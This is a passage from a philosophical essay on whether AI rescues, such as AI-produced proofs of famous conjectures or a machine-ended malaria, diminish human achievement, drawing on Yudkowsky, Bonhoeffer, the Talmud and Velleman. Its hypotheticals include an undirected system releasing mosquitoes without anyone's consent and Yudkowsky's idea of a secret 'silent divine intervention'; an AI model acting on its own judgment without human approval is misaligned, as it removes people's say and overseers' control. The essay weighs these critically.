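Most mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof because OpenAI also published it in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match OpenAI's written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI said its models may have found two separate proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told mathematicians at the Royal Society that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

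At the end of October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another prize problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations physicists have relied on for decades, is mathematically sound. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five outside physicists, who accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. But they said that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written version, which remained unpublished. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI supplied labour that the field was short of, rather than an idea from outside it.

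On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he said, Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. On the same day he and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force, which would go further than OpenAI's result.

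Reports differ on how far outsiders have checked these two results. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* said on 22 November that specialists had certified the Riemann proof. But a later article, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, said nobody outside the teams had yet reported confirming that either Lean file states the real problem. It added that the authors had not released a numerical certificate that the new fluid proof depends on. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the Riemann proof. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in an approved publication and then survive at least two years of scrutiny, so it could not award a prize for either result before late 2028.

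### The enzyme that several groups were studying

The best-known biological case of 2026 is closer to the malaria example, although it has not cured anyone. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

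About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to study more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people gave the initial instructions and ran the lab experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow. Nobody yet knows what this system does, and outside scientists had not reviewed the paper when Anthropic announced it.

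Other researchers had already made the same discovery or come close to it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* noted that the enzyme was known from previous studies. Anthropic claimed that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the repeats and the other parts of the system. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described something comparable. A few days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been sharing its research with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that he thought Claude's finding matched their work.

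If the Copenhagen group is right, Anthropic gave the AI too much credit. Even if the group is wrong, at least two groups of human scientists were working on the same small part of biology at about the same time. This is common in the history of science, and it usually means that earlier work had brought the discovery within reach. The agents had unusual freedom, but people had compiled the database they searched and described the type of enzyme they were looking for. The discovery therefore had little in common with a rescue from outside.

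### What mathematicians miss in a proof they cannot read

The 2026 proofs are most clearly outside help in that people do not understand them. Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

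Klowden and Tao had described this problem in March. They wrote that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before checking the details. A good proof gives a causal account of which steps mattered most, which ideas were new, and why the method worked. An AI trained only to be formally correct could produce "odorless" proofs that pass every check but from which readers learn very little. They also wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI. Within six months OpenAI's agents had made that claim look dated, although people had steered them.

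Klowden and Tao's standard for a proof sounds like Aristotle's standard for a plot, but the two differ. Every step of a valid proof follows necessarily from earlier ones, so the proof satisfies Aristotle's rule even if no reader can see why it works.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes their central claim, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), famous problems have served as landmarks because solving one usually meant that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until it could go into a textbook. AI companies use the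 same problems to measure their models, and the medallists worry that a fast supply of true-or-false verdicts will destroy the conditions in which ideas grow. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by solving problems. They add that even a correct and original idea from an AI needs mathematicians to develop it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less troubled. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding has always changed. Although he works for an AI company, his example is a good one: no single person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, an entirely human result that runs to thousands of pages. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together.

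The Riemann proof produced a sharper disagreement. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge by imagining a library that contains every possible book, in which Alpöge had found the right volume and did not claim to have written it in the usual sense. This fits Bradford's account quite well, since finding the book could be a real achievement, though a different one from writing it. Calegari concluded that "the work on RH can begin", because people can now try to understand why the hypothesis is true.

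The lack of understanding may well be temporary, then. Mathematicians were also suspicious of the first big computer-assisted proofs, such as the proof of the four colour theorem, but in time they agreed on ways to check and present them. Whether the same happens here depends on how many people still want to do the slow work of understanding an answer once it is known.

Maynard says that the Navier–Stokes problem was never only about the answer. Malaria research, however, is mostly about stopping malaria. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and few patients minded. An unexplained cure is risky in practice, because medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean and has to rely on trials. That risk is a reason to test the cure carefully, but it has little to do with the deus ex machina objection.

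### Chess after superhuman engines

Klowden and Tao use chess to argue that people can carry on with an activity after machines surpass them at it. People once treated chess as a test of intelligence, but they stopped when engines began to beat the best players by searching through huge numbers of positions. No grandmaster can now beat a top engine, but chess is thriving. Players train with engines, use them to re-examine old openings, and look for weaknesses in the engines. They have also invented forms of competition that allow different amounts of computer help.

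This is good evidence that a superior machine need not push people out of an activity they enjoy. It is weaker evidence about the objection, because players can start a new game after a chess engine wins, while some problems can be solved only once. If a machine ends malaria, no human campaign can end it later, and nobody should want the disease back to allow another attempt. Mathematics falls somewhere in between. If a machine proves the Riemann hypothesis first, a person can no longer be the first to prove it but can still find a better proof.

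### How much direction is enough

The 2026 cases are variants of (b), with less human understanding than (b) assumes and sometimes much less human work. None is like the undirected system in (c), because OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and moved the agents between them, Alpöge chose his approach, and Anthropic's scientists gave the instructions and ran the experiments.

A series of small steps leads from (b) to (c). In the first, the AI suggests malaria as a target and the researchers agree. In the second, they ask it to tackle whichever disease kills the most children, and leave the choice to it. In the third, it plans and carries out the whole project while people watch and could stop it. In the last, nobody is watching. Human direction shrinks at every step, and there is no obvious point at which the rescue starts to come from outside. The last step is probably the largest change,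 because until then people have at least let the rescue happen.

Premise 3 is therefore a matter of degree. It is false, or nearly so, when researchers use AI to reach a goal they have chosen, and mostly true when a system acts with nobody in charge, even though people built it. The companies mostly promise something closer to the first case, which limits the objection considerably.

It also suggests an easy remedy. Before releasing its mosquitoes, the system in (c) could put the plan to the governments of the affected countries and wait for an answer. If they agreed, the same cure would arrive a little later, but it would depend on a human decision. A defender of the objection might still object that a patient who consents to an operation has not cured himself. That is true, but the complaint is then about who did the work rather than where the rescue came from.

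## Rescuers who displace the people they rescue

The published work closest to the deus ex machina objection is Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). Yudkowsky is an AI safety researcher best known today for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but in this post he imagines that things go well. It belongs to his "fun theory" series, about what a future without today's hardships would need to contain for people to want to live in it. He suspects that people would rather not share such a future with anyone vastly more capable than they are.

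### Aslan and the Minds

Yudkowsky's simplest example is C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children enter Narnia, where the White Witch has made it winter for a hundred years, and fight her with the help of Aslan, a talking lion. Yudkowsky points out that Aslan does nearly everything. He gathers an army before the children arrive, could have led it without them, and defeats the Witch himself. The children are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if Lewis had left out the lion and let the children lead the army.

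This is a little unfair to Lewis. In the final battle Edmund, one of the boys, breaks the wand that the Witch is using to turn Aslan's soldiers to stone. But another scene supports Yudkowsky better than anything he mentions. When a wolf attacks the two girls, Aslan tells his followers to stand back so that their brother Peter can kill it and prove himself. Peter is in real danger, but he gets his chance only because Aslan chooses not to step in.

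Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about the Culture, a society in a series of science fiction novels by Iain M. Banks. Its citizens neither have nor need money, and they live in perfect health for about four hundred years. Superintelligences called Minds run the ships and habitats they live on. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless". The Culture copes by doing good works among less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky doesn't think this can help, because the Minds would do the good works better and faster, and giving people "cute little roles" does not make those people needed. Peter's fight with the wolf is arguably such a role.

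He then asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have everything the Culture offers, including the technology, the long healthy lives and the freedom, without any Minds "around to usurp the role of main character". He expects someone to reply that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth, and he answers that the Minds are then a "necessary evil". That doesn't follow, since something can be necessary without being an evil. But a reader who would prefer the Culture without Minds has accepted something very like step 5 of the objection, that the Minds count against the Culture in one respect, even if their benefits outweigh this.

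Yudkowsky spends much of the post denying accusations he expects from readers. He does not want to ban minds greater than human or keep them in chains, and he assumes that a large enough universe already contains some. He wants people to grow into Minds themselves at a "eudaimonic" rate, from the Greek word for flourishing, which is fast enough to keep life interesting but slow enough for people to absorb each change. People born later could start out as Minds, or could be content by temperament to live beside them. He is concerned about people already alive, who never agreed to give up their place, and he refuses to "amputate someone else's destiny" on his own authority.

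Yudkowsky concludes that the first superintelligence should not be conscious, if its designers can manage that. Creating a new kind of conscious being is hard to undo, and an unconscious system would not be another character in the story. But this only partly solves the problem, because an unconscious system that ran every laboratory would displace scientists as thoroughly as a conscious one. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his short summary of the series, he also asks for AIs that are not "meddlesome," and that condition probably matters more.

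### Contrivance and displacement

Aslan's rescue in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* would pass Aristotle's test because Lewis prepares for it carefully. Long before Aslan appears, the children hear that he is on the move, and an old rhyme foretells that his return will end the winter. But he still takes over the children's war. The naval officer's rescue in *Lord of the Flies* has the opposite fault. It is contrived, but it leaves the boys to live their own lives once they are off the island.

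A rescue can be contrived without displacing many people, because contrivance depends on what came before the rescue and displacement depends on what it leaves people to do. The rescue by the undirected system in case (c) may be contrived, but if the system ends malaria and then switches itself off, it displaces hardly anyone. Malaria researchers would have to find other work, and most would be delighted to. For mathematicians, the Navier–Stokes proof was nearly the reverse. It was hardly a rescue from outside, but the Fields medallists still worried about what students would have left to learn on.

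Displacement also has obvious victims, the people who feel useless, whereas it is hard to say whom a contrived ending harms. Yudkowsky appeals to this harm in *31 Laws of Fun*, where he writes that most people don't like being overshadowed, and that losing the status of main character is "undesirable in fiction and probably in real life". He is right to say "probably", since he argues in "Serious Stories", another post in the series, that a good story and a good life can need different things.

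The drawback for defenders of the objection is that this complaint is mostly about how people would live after the rescue. It is closer to the question Amodei's imagined critic asked about meaning than to a judgement on how a hardship ended. It also depends on what people are like. Yudkowsky accepts that people with different emotions, who did not mind being unnecessary, could live quite happily alongside the Minds.

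### Would people mind?

Several of Yudkowsky's readers said they would not mind being displaced. In the comments on *Amputation of Destiny*, one wrote that he would definitely want superintelligences nearby, if only for the diversity. He did not expect to be the main character anyway, and he did not care who was, "as long as story continues". A world with greater minds might well give him a better story.

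This is a good reply, because almost none of the eight billion people alive has a leading part in the history of medicine. It makes little difference to a bus driver in Leeds whether a stranger in Basel or a machine in Texas cures malaria. People do take pride in what their group achieves, as football supporters do, so it would be a real loss to some of them if humanity no longer came first. But having nothing useful to do would be a much greater loss, and Yudkowsky's phrase "main character" covers both.

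Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was treating every goal as if it were valuable for its own sake. When a tap breaks, people call a plumber without worrying about self-reliance. Disease seems similar, since most people who want to be rid of malaria would not insist that humans find the cure.

A third reader complained that Yudkowsky had only reported his intuitions, not argued for them. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know what else an argument about ultimate values could be, beyond describing cases that bring out the preference. He may be right, but then his case is only as strong as the agreement it wins, and it was winning little from an audience that knew his work well.

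Banks gave his own answer in a later Culture novel, *Look to Windward*, in which a famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. It could, easily, but it tells him that this takes nothing away from what he has done, and compares him to someone who climbs a mountain when an aircraft could have taken him to the top. The comparison works for activities that people value for the doing, as chess players still value chess. *David Udell's Shortform* explains that in the future the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines in his book *Deep Utopia*, machines could also do people's leisure for them. Anyone who wanted to know a subject could have the knowledge put painlessly into their head, so studying it from books would be "just masochism". This argument has more force for a student who only wants to know chemistry than for a climber, who wants to have climbed the mountain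 rather than to be at the top.

Other readers thought the Culture's citizens could not do without the Minds. One argued that ambitious people chasing military glory have brought down every human civilisation so far, and that only something stronger than all of them can stop the next attempt. This is a serious argument for a guardian, much like the argument for a police force. But a guardian only has to prevent conquest, not write symphonies or answer every question that people could work out for themselves. Yudkowsky could accept such a guardian and still want the Minds to keep out of everything else.

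The same reader used the theory of trade to suggest that the Minds would go on needing humans. Even if one country is better than another at making everything, both gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. Someone in the thread tested this with numbers. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. If both exist anyway, the human should make widgets. But if the human uses up resources that could support another Mind, replacing the human would increase output. Two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them, while a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Even on the more hopeful assumption that both exist anyway, the human contributes one widget in 501, which would not do much for anyone who felt useless.

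Yudkowsky's own proposal raised the most awkward question. If people are free to grow into Minds, some will want to do it immediately, and whoever gets there first will overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested fencing off the people who grow too fast, or slowing how fast they experience time, so that by the clock everyone improves at a similar pace. A later commenter objected that people care how fast they experience time, and that a society whose members lived at different speeds would split apart. He argued that whoever started ahead would stay ahead, and the others would resent it.

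Yudkowsky's complaint is ambiguous here. If Minds are a problem because they are superior, a human who becomes one poses the same problem. If they are a problem because they are not human, the complaint becomes a version of premise 3, and someone has to explain why a superior who used to be a neighbour is easier to live with. Perhaps she is. A village may be prouder of a local girl who becomes a surgeon than of a surgeon from elsewhere, but having a local surgeon doesn't make the patients any more useful during the operation.

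### Help that leaves the choices to people

A few days later Yudkowsky asked how a much stronger being could help people without running their lives. *Free to Optimize* (2009) starts with judges, who often follow earlier rulings even when they think they could now make a better one. Yudkowsky had once put this down to reverence for the past, but he changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, that predictable courts let people sign contracts and make plans. On this view the law has to be steady enough for people to improve their own lives, but it does not have to make the world perfect.

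A human helper cannot foresee and arrange everything, so the person being helped always has something left to do, but a superhuman helper might leave nothing. Its help could be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, or people could rely on it so completely that they stop trying, as some children of very rich parents do. Yudkowsky rejects pretending that no help will come as a solution because, he says, people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they are steering them.

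He illustrates the loss of dependence with an AI whose goal is for a woman to end up with at least $1 million. It correctly predicts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the missing $250. She seems to have done 99.975% of the work. But if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given her the whole million. A second AI gives her $1 million whatever she does. If she earns *e*, the first AI leaves her with the larger of *e* and $1 million, while the second leaves her with *e* plus $1 million.

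| She earns | Total with a top-up | Total with a flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up, nothing she does changes the total until she passes a million, whereas with the flat gift every dollar she earns adds to it. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI, which gives the flat gift, "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

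One commenter objected that her choices still matter with the top-up, since they decide whether she gets rich by working or by doing nothing. That is true, and someone who cares mainly about the work itself may not mind the top-up. Another commenter compared the two AIs to government benefits. He would much rather have fixed rules for what people get when they lose a job than an official who decides, case by case, how much help would be good for him.

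Yudkowsky does not apply any of this to disease. If he were trying to cure cancer, he writes, he would not care whether he or the AI did it, "just so long as it ended up cured". He had already said in *Amputation of Destiny* that rescue from suffering should be fast and then finished. He came closer than any other writer to stating the deus ex machina objection, but he exempts medicine, the case it fits best.

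For the rest of life, he proposes that a superhuman helper should give people a world with better rules and then stay out of it. These rules would be as stable and easy to understand as gravity, and people would make their own futures within them. Gravity makes no exceptions, so people don't plead with it for one. They have learned how it works and used it. *Just Make a New Rule* defends ordinary human laws similarly. Traffic laws exist so that people can use the road without killing each other, and they leave people free to decide what they value.

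Some readers still felt managed. One wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up", and said he would lose all motivation if he knew somebody had made the rules easier for him. Another worried that the improved rules would be too complicated for humans to follow, which would amount to living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky answered the second objection by saying that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them.

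The demand for fundamental choices is harder to satisfy, but nobody has ever had them. People make all their choices within conditions they did not pick, including gravity, the need for sleep and, in much of Africa, malaria. Better rules would differ from these conditions because somebody would have chosen them, and people tend to resent limits set by others more than limits set by nature. Asking people first would help, as it did in case (c).

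A cure for malaria looks a lot like one of Yudkowsky's better rules. Once the disease is gone, children grow up, fall out with their parents and choose careers without anyone managing their lives for them. Even the undirected system could pass his test if it stopped there, though passing would not make a contrived rescue any less contrived. *Free to Optimize* is a fairly good answer to the complaint about displacement, but it has no bearing on where the cure came from.

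### Bonhoeffer on the God who fills gaps

Yudkowsky says in passing that Christianity has "exactly the same problem" as Narnia. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a Lutheran pastor who joined the resistance to Hitler, worried about something similar and also used the term "deus ex machina" for it. The Nazis arrested him in April 1943, and from Tegel prison in Berlin he wrote to his friend Eberhard Bethge about what Christianity could mean to people who had learned to live without religion.

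In a letter of 30 April 1944, Bonhoeffer complains that religious people bring God in where human knowledge ends or human strength fails. He calls this God a deus ex machina. He objects that such a God has less and less to do as people learn to solve problems on their own, and that the idea exploits human weakness. He wants to speak of God at the centre of life, where people are strong and happy, and not only at its edges.

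In the letter of 16 July, Bonhoeffer describes how law, politics and science each learned to manage without God as a working assumption. He treats this as the world's coming of age and does not regret it, because he thinks God wants people to live as adults who can run their lives without him. He says religion sends people in distress to a powerful God who will step in, but the God of the Bible lets the world push him out and onto a cross. He concludes that "only the suffering God can help".

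Replacing "God" with "AI" in Bonhoeffer's letters gives the objection only partial support. The April letter does not fit very well. Like Plato's joke about playwrights who use gods as an excuse, it is about a God whom people invoke to cover what they don't know, and a working vaccine does not hide anyone's ignorance. The July letter fits better, because an adult who takes every difficulty to a machine has arguably stopped behaving like an adult. But the world Bonhoeffer described came of age partly through science, and researchers who build an AI to design vaccines are continuing that work. He would have had more to say to people who put off acting because they expected a machine to save them. He himself joined a conspiracy against Hitler rather than wait for God to remove him. Four days after he wrote the July letter, his fellow conspirators tried and failed to kill Hitler, and the Nazis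 hanged Bonhoeffer the following April.

### The oven of Akhnai

In a story from the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, sages reject help from heaven even though it is correct (Bava Metzia 59b). Rabbi Eliezer holds that an oven cut into sections and reassembled with sand between them cannot become ritually impure, and the other sages hold that it can. When his arguments fail, he calls for miracles. A carob tree moves, a stream runs backwards and the walls of the study hall begin to lean, but the sages reply that none of this proves anything about the oven. Finally a voice from heaven announces that Rabbi Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua answers with a line from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi explains that God has already given people the law, and that the law requires them to follow the majority. Years afterwards the prophet Elijah reports that God smiled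 and said his children had defeated him.

Sigal Samuel's *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (Vox, December 2025) applies the story to AI. Samuel asks whether anyone should build a godlike AI, even if it turned out to be wise and good. She put the question to two men who share the rabbis' names. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, who is among the most cited living scientists, agreed with his namesake. He said human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason, so a godlike intelligence "could not decide for us what we want".

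Yudkowsky mostly sided with Rabbi Eliezer. He would like a superintelligence to work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, and to act where most of them would firmly agree. He calls this "coherent extrapolated volition". He told Samuel that perhaps it should be "the silent divine intervention", so that nobody would have to choose whether to obey a voice that knew better. This is hard to reconcile with *Free to Optimize*, in which he wanted a world without meddling gods and refused to let the helper deceive people. If the voice acts in secret, the sages have no chance to vote on whether to obey it. His example was the destruction of a laboratory in North Korea, so he may have been thinking of emergencies rather than everyday life.

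The philosopher Ruth Chang gave Samuel a narrower rule. She thinks an AI should recognise choices that are hard because neither option is better, such as whether to become a nun or a mother, and hand them back to people. She also fears that people who let machines make most of their decisions would lose the skill of judging what matters. Samuel compares this to the theologian John Hick's idea that God keeps a certain distance from human affairs so that people can develop their own character.

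An article in The Jerusalem Post uses the same Talmudic story to raise the question of why we shouldn't hand everything over to AI if it diagnoses cancer better than any radiologist and settles disputes more fairly than any judge. Diagnosis and judging need different answers. The sages could outvote heaven about the oven because the law had made the question theirs to decide, but no vote can settle whether a patient has a tumour. Jewish law also allows people to break almost any commandment to save a life, so the Talmud would be an odd place to find a reason for refusing a cure. The story therefore gives good support for keeping human judges but little for letting malaria continue until humans can end it themselves.

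Retellings often leave out how badly things go afterwards. The sages burn everything that Rabbi Eliezer had declared pure and ban him from their company. Crops fail. Rabban Gamliel, the head of the sages, nearly drowns in a storm at sea, which dies down only when he pleads that he acted to stop disputes from multiplying, not for his own honour. He dies later, after Rabbi Eliezer prays in grief. The story upholds the sages' authority over the law but shows them using it unkindly.

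Some rabbis today object to AI for reasons much closer to Yudkowsky's. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* describes a meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where strictly Orthodox rabbis planned a communal fast against the technology, although other strictly Orthodox groups mocked the idea of a ban. The Lakewood rabbis argued that studying the Torah requires *ameilut*, or toil, and that a machine cannot perform good deeds on a person's behalf. For them the effort is part of the duty, so getting an answer from a chatbot does not fulfill it. Medicine is different because a doctor's duty is to the patient, who does not benefit from how hard the doctor worked to find the cure.

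### Rescue as a gift

Many Christians would reverse Yudkowsky's complaint. The letter to the Ephesians calls salvation "the gift of God", not the result of people's own works, so that nobody can boast. In the early fifth century, a monk named Pelagius taught that people could choose to live without sin using their natural abilities. Augustine replied that even the will to do good depends on God's help, and the western church sided with Augustine. In this tradition, the mistake is to think that people can save themselves, and an unearned rescue is the best possible ending. Tolkien had the same belief in mind when he praised the sudden joyful turn in fairy tales.

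The gospels also include the parable of the prodigal son, in which an elder brother thinks a gift has spoiled the story. The younger brother wastes his inheritance and comes home destitute, and their father throws a party. The elder brother, who has worked on the farm for years, refuses to go in. He has a point about fairness, but the party takes nothing away from his years of work, and his father tells him that everything on the farm is already his. A malaria researcher who could not be glad about a cure because a machine had found it would be much like the elder brother.

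Yudkowsky had made fun of the Christian heaven as an eternity of singing hymns. In the comments on *31 Laws of Fun*, a reader who had once studied at a Bible college pointed out that the last chapters of the Bible are mostly about other things. They promise that God will wipe away every tear and end death, mourning and pain. Believers who hope for this don't see it as a drawback that God will do it for them.

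Christians can give reasons why this rescue does not displace anybody. According to the doctrine, people could never have saved themselves, so they have missed no achievement. That reason is harder to apply to disease, since people have already eradicated smallpox. Christians also believe that the gift of salvation leaves people with plenty to do. Bonhoeffer, who rejected God as a stage machine, never stopped believing in salvation as a gift. In his 1937 book *Discipleship*, he attacked "cheap grace", forgiveness that people accept without changing how they live.

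Anselm of Canterbury's *Why God Became Man*, finished in 1098, is one of the most influential Christian accounts of salvation, and it partly supports the objection. Anselm asked why God could not have saved humanity through an angel or a newly made, sinless man. He answered that people would then have owed everything to a being who was not God and become its servants, which would not have restored their dignity. He also thought the rescuer had to belong to the human race, so that the race could rise again through one of its own. On Anselm's reasoning, Christ is not an outside rescuer, because he is human as well as divine.

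An AI would be much more like the angel. Anselm's worry applies to it only if people who owe their lives to something become its servants, and they do not always. Penicillin has saved millions of people without making them its servants. But people who are rescued might be less free if the rescuer, or the company that owned it, could withdraw the cure or ask for something in return.

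## How the way a hardship ends can change the value of a life

A rescuer who displaces people harms them in a way they can feel, because they have less to do afterwards. Premise 4 requires a different kind of harm. In the malaria example, the survivors' days are equally good however the disease ends, so if the ending matters to them, it must do so without making any of those days worse. Several philosophers think this is possible because how well a life goes for someone depends on how its parts are connected as well as on how good each part is. If they are right, narrative value is part of lived welfare, and a bad plot can harm the person who lives through it.

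### A rising life and a falling life

The philosopher David Velleman gave the best-known argument for this view in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He describes two lives to show why a good life might not be just a string of good years. In the first, a person has a deprived childhood and struggles for years, then finds success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. In the second, a person has a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then a series of disasters and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still call the first life better.

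He means better for the person who lives it, not more enjoyable to read about. He doesn't insist that the rising life is better. His argument depends only on the claim that a reasonable person could think so, because if a life's value were simply the sum of its moments, nobody could reasonably prefer either life.

Suppose someone has ten bad years, which score −5 each, and ten good years, which score +5 each:

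(10 × −5) + (10 × +5) = −50 + 50 = 0

The sum is zero in either order. Anyone who thinks that the order matters, and who accepts these scores, has to add a further term, *R*, for how the events are related:

value of the life = sum of the yearly scores + *R*

If *R* is +10 for the rising life and −10 for the falling one, the rising life is 20 points better. Philosophers disagree about what *R* depends on, and some deny that a separate term is needed.

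Velleman also uses biographies as an example. Readers can learn from the opening chapters how well someone's childhood went and still have very little idea how good her life will turn out to be. They don't treat her good early years as a surplus that later misfortunes must cancel before her life can count as bad, as they would if a life's value were the sum of the value of its years.

### The election and the lottery

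Velleman does not think that good things count for more just because they come later. He borrows the philosopher Michael Slote's example of two politicians. One gains power after a long time without it, while the other holds the same office when young and then loses it for good. Velleman imagines offering a politician who knows nothing about his own life ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would not mind which, but he would if he learned that the later success would follow a slow climb and the earlier one would come just before a sudden fall.

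Velleman then compares two endings to the politician's years of toil. In one he wins an election, and in the other he wins the lottery and retires young, with the same improvement in his welfare. The election would be "a well-earned reward" and would prove his struggles a good investment, while the lottery would be "a windfall in relation to which his struggles were superfluous". Velleman concludes that benefits of equal size might contribute differently to the value of a life. He plainly prefers the election, but he does not say that the lottery win makes the politician's life bad, or that the politician would have done better to go on struggling.

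### Ten bad years of marriage

Velleman also compares two lives that each include ten years of unhappy marriage. In one, the person divorces and immediately marries someone else, happily. In the other, the couple stay together and their relationship matures into a happy one. Velleman supposes that the person who divorces regards the ten years as a dead loss, while the person who stays sees them as the foundation of later happiness. The bad years were equally bad at the time, but he thinks the happy outcome redeems them only in the marriage that lasts. In a footnote he adds a case in between, in which the person learns lessons from the failed first marriage that help the second succeed. He considers that better than a dead loss.

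Velleman says much the same about learning from misfortune. If the value of a life were just the sum of the value of its moments, someone invited to learn from a personal tragedy could answer, "No, I think I'll read a book instead," because an equally useful lesson from a book would make up for just as much of the loss. He thinks people care about learning from the tragedy itself because doing so gives the tragedy a place in their progress through life.

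Velleman tests whether the divorced person is worse off simply because she wanted her first marriage to work and it did not. He supposes that throughout those ten years she also longed, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but did nothing about it. Each life then fulfils one of her desires and frustrates the other. He still prefers the life in which the marriage survives, because she had worked for that and had only daydreamed about leaving.

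### What shape and redemption imply about a rescue

These cases suggest accounts of *R* that differ on outside rescues. Suppose a doctor in Mali spends ten years treating malaria and running drug trials, while she and her children fall ill every rainy season. Then the disease ends and she has ten good years. Each of the first ten years scores −5 and each of the next ten scores +5, no matter who or what ended the disease.

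On the shape account, a life is better if it rises. The doctor's life rises by ten points a year halfway through, whether the cause is the human campaign in case (a) or the undirected system in case (c). *R* is the same in both, so being rescued by the system is as good as winning through the campaign. Someone who holds this account has reason to regret a delay in the rescue, but not the rescue itself.

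On the redemption account, a good outcome redeems the bad years only if they contributed to it. The outcome redeems the doctor's work if her trials helped the campaign succeed, and at least partly redeems it if the undirected system learned from her published results. If the system started from the mosquito's genome and would have succeeded without her, her trials were wasted. The verdict therefore depends on what the rescuer used, not on whether it was human. A system that had learned from every malaria paper ever published would redeem far more human effort than the chemist who finds a cure while trying to make paint.

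The doctor's own illness is harder to redeem. Her fevers did nothing to bring about the cure, unless they gave her a reason to work harder or she was a patient in one of the trials. Most of the suffering that malaria causes also contributes nothing to a cure, and this would be true even if humans ended the disease themselves. Her hard years could still be redeemed after a machine ends malaria, if the clinics she built go on to treat other diseases.

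### Kauppinen's formula

The agency account gives the objection much clearer support. On this account, a good outcome is worth more to a person if she brought it about. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, offers a formula:

narrative value of an event = its contribution to the person's goals × the value of those goals × the degree to which she deserves success because of what she did

In Kauppinen's formula, the narrative value of a life is the sum of what each event contributes to the person's goals, including goals adopted only later. Events that hinder a goal count against the total. The formula includes the value of the goal because a life spent successfully counting blades of grass is not a very good one. Kauppinen admits that nobody can measure these quantities exactly and offers the formula as a rough guide.

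People deserve success, in his sense, when they use the abilities that make them agents, such as intelligence and self-control. This is different from moral merit. His example of undeserved success is a farmer who leaves out a sack of rice. Ducks happen to spread the grain over his field, a neighbour's cows fertilise it and the rain waters it, while the farmer is having an affair with the neighbour's spouse. The harvest adds little to the value of the farmer's story.

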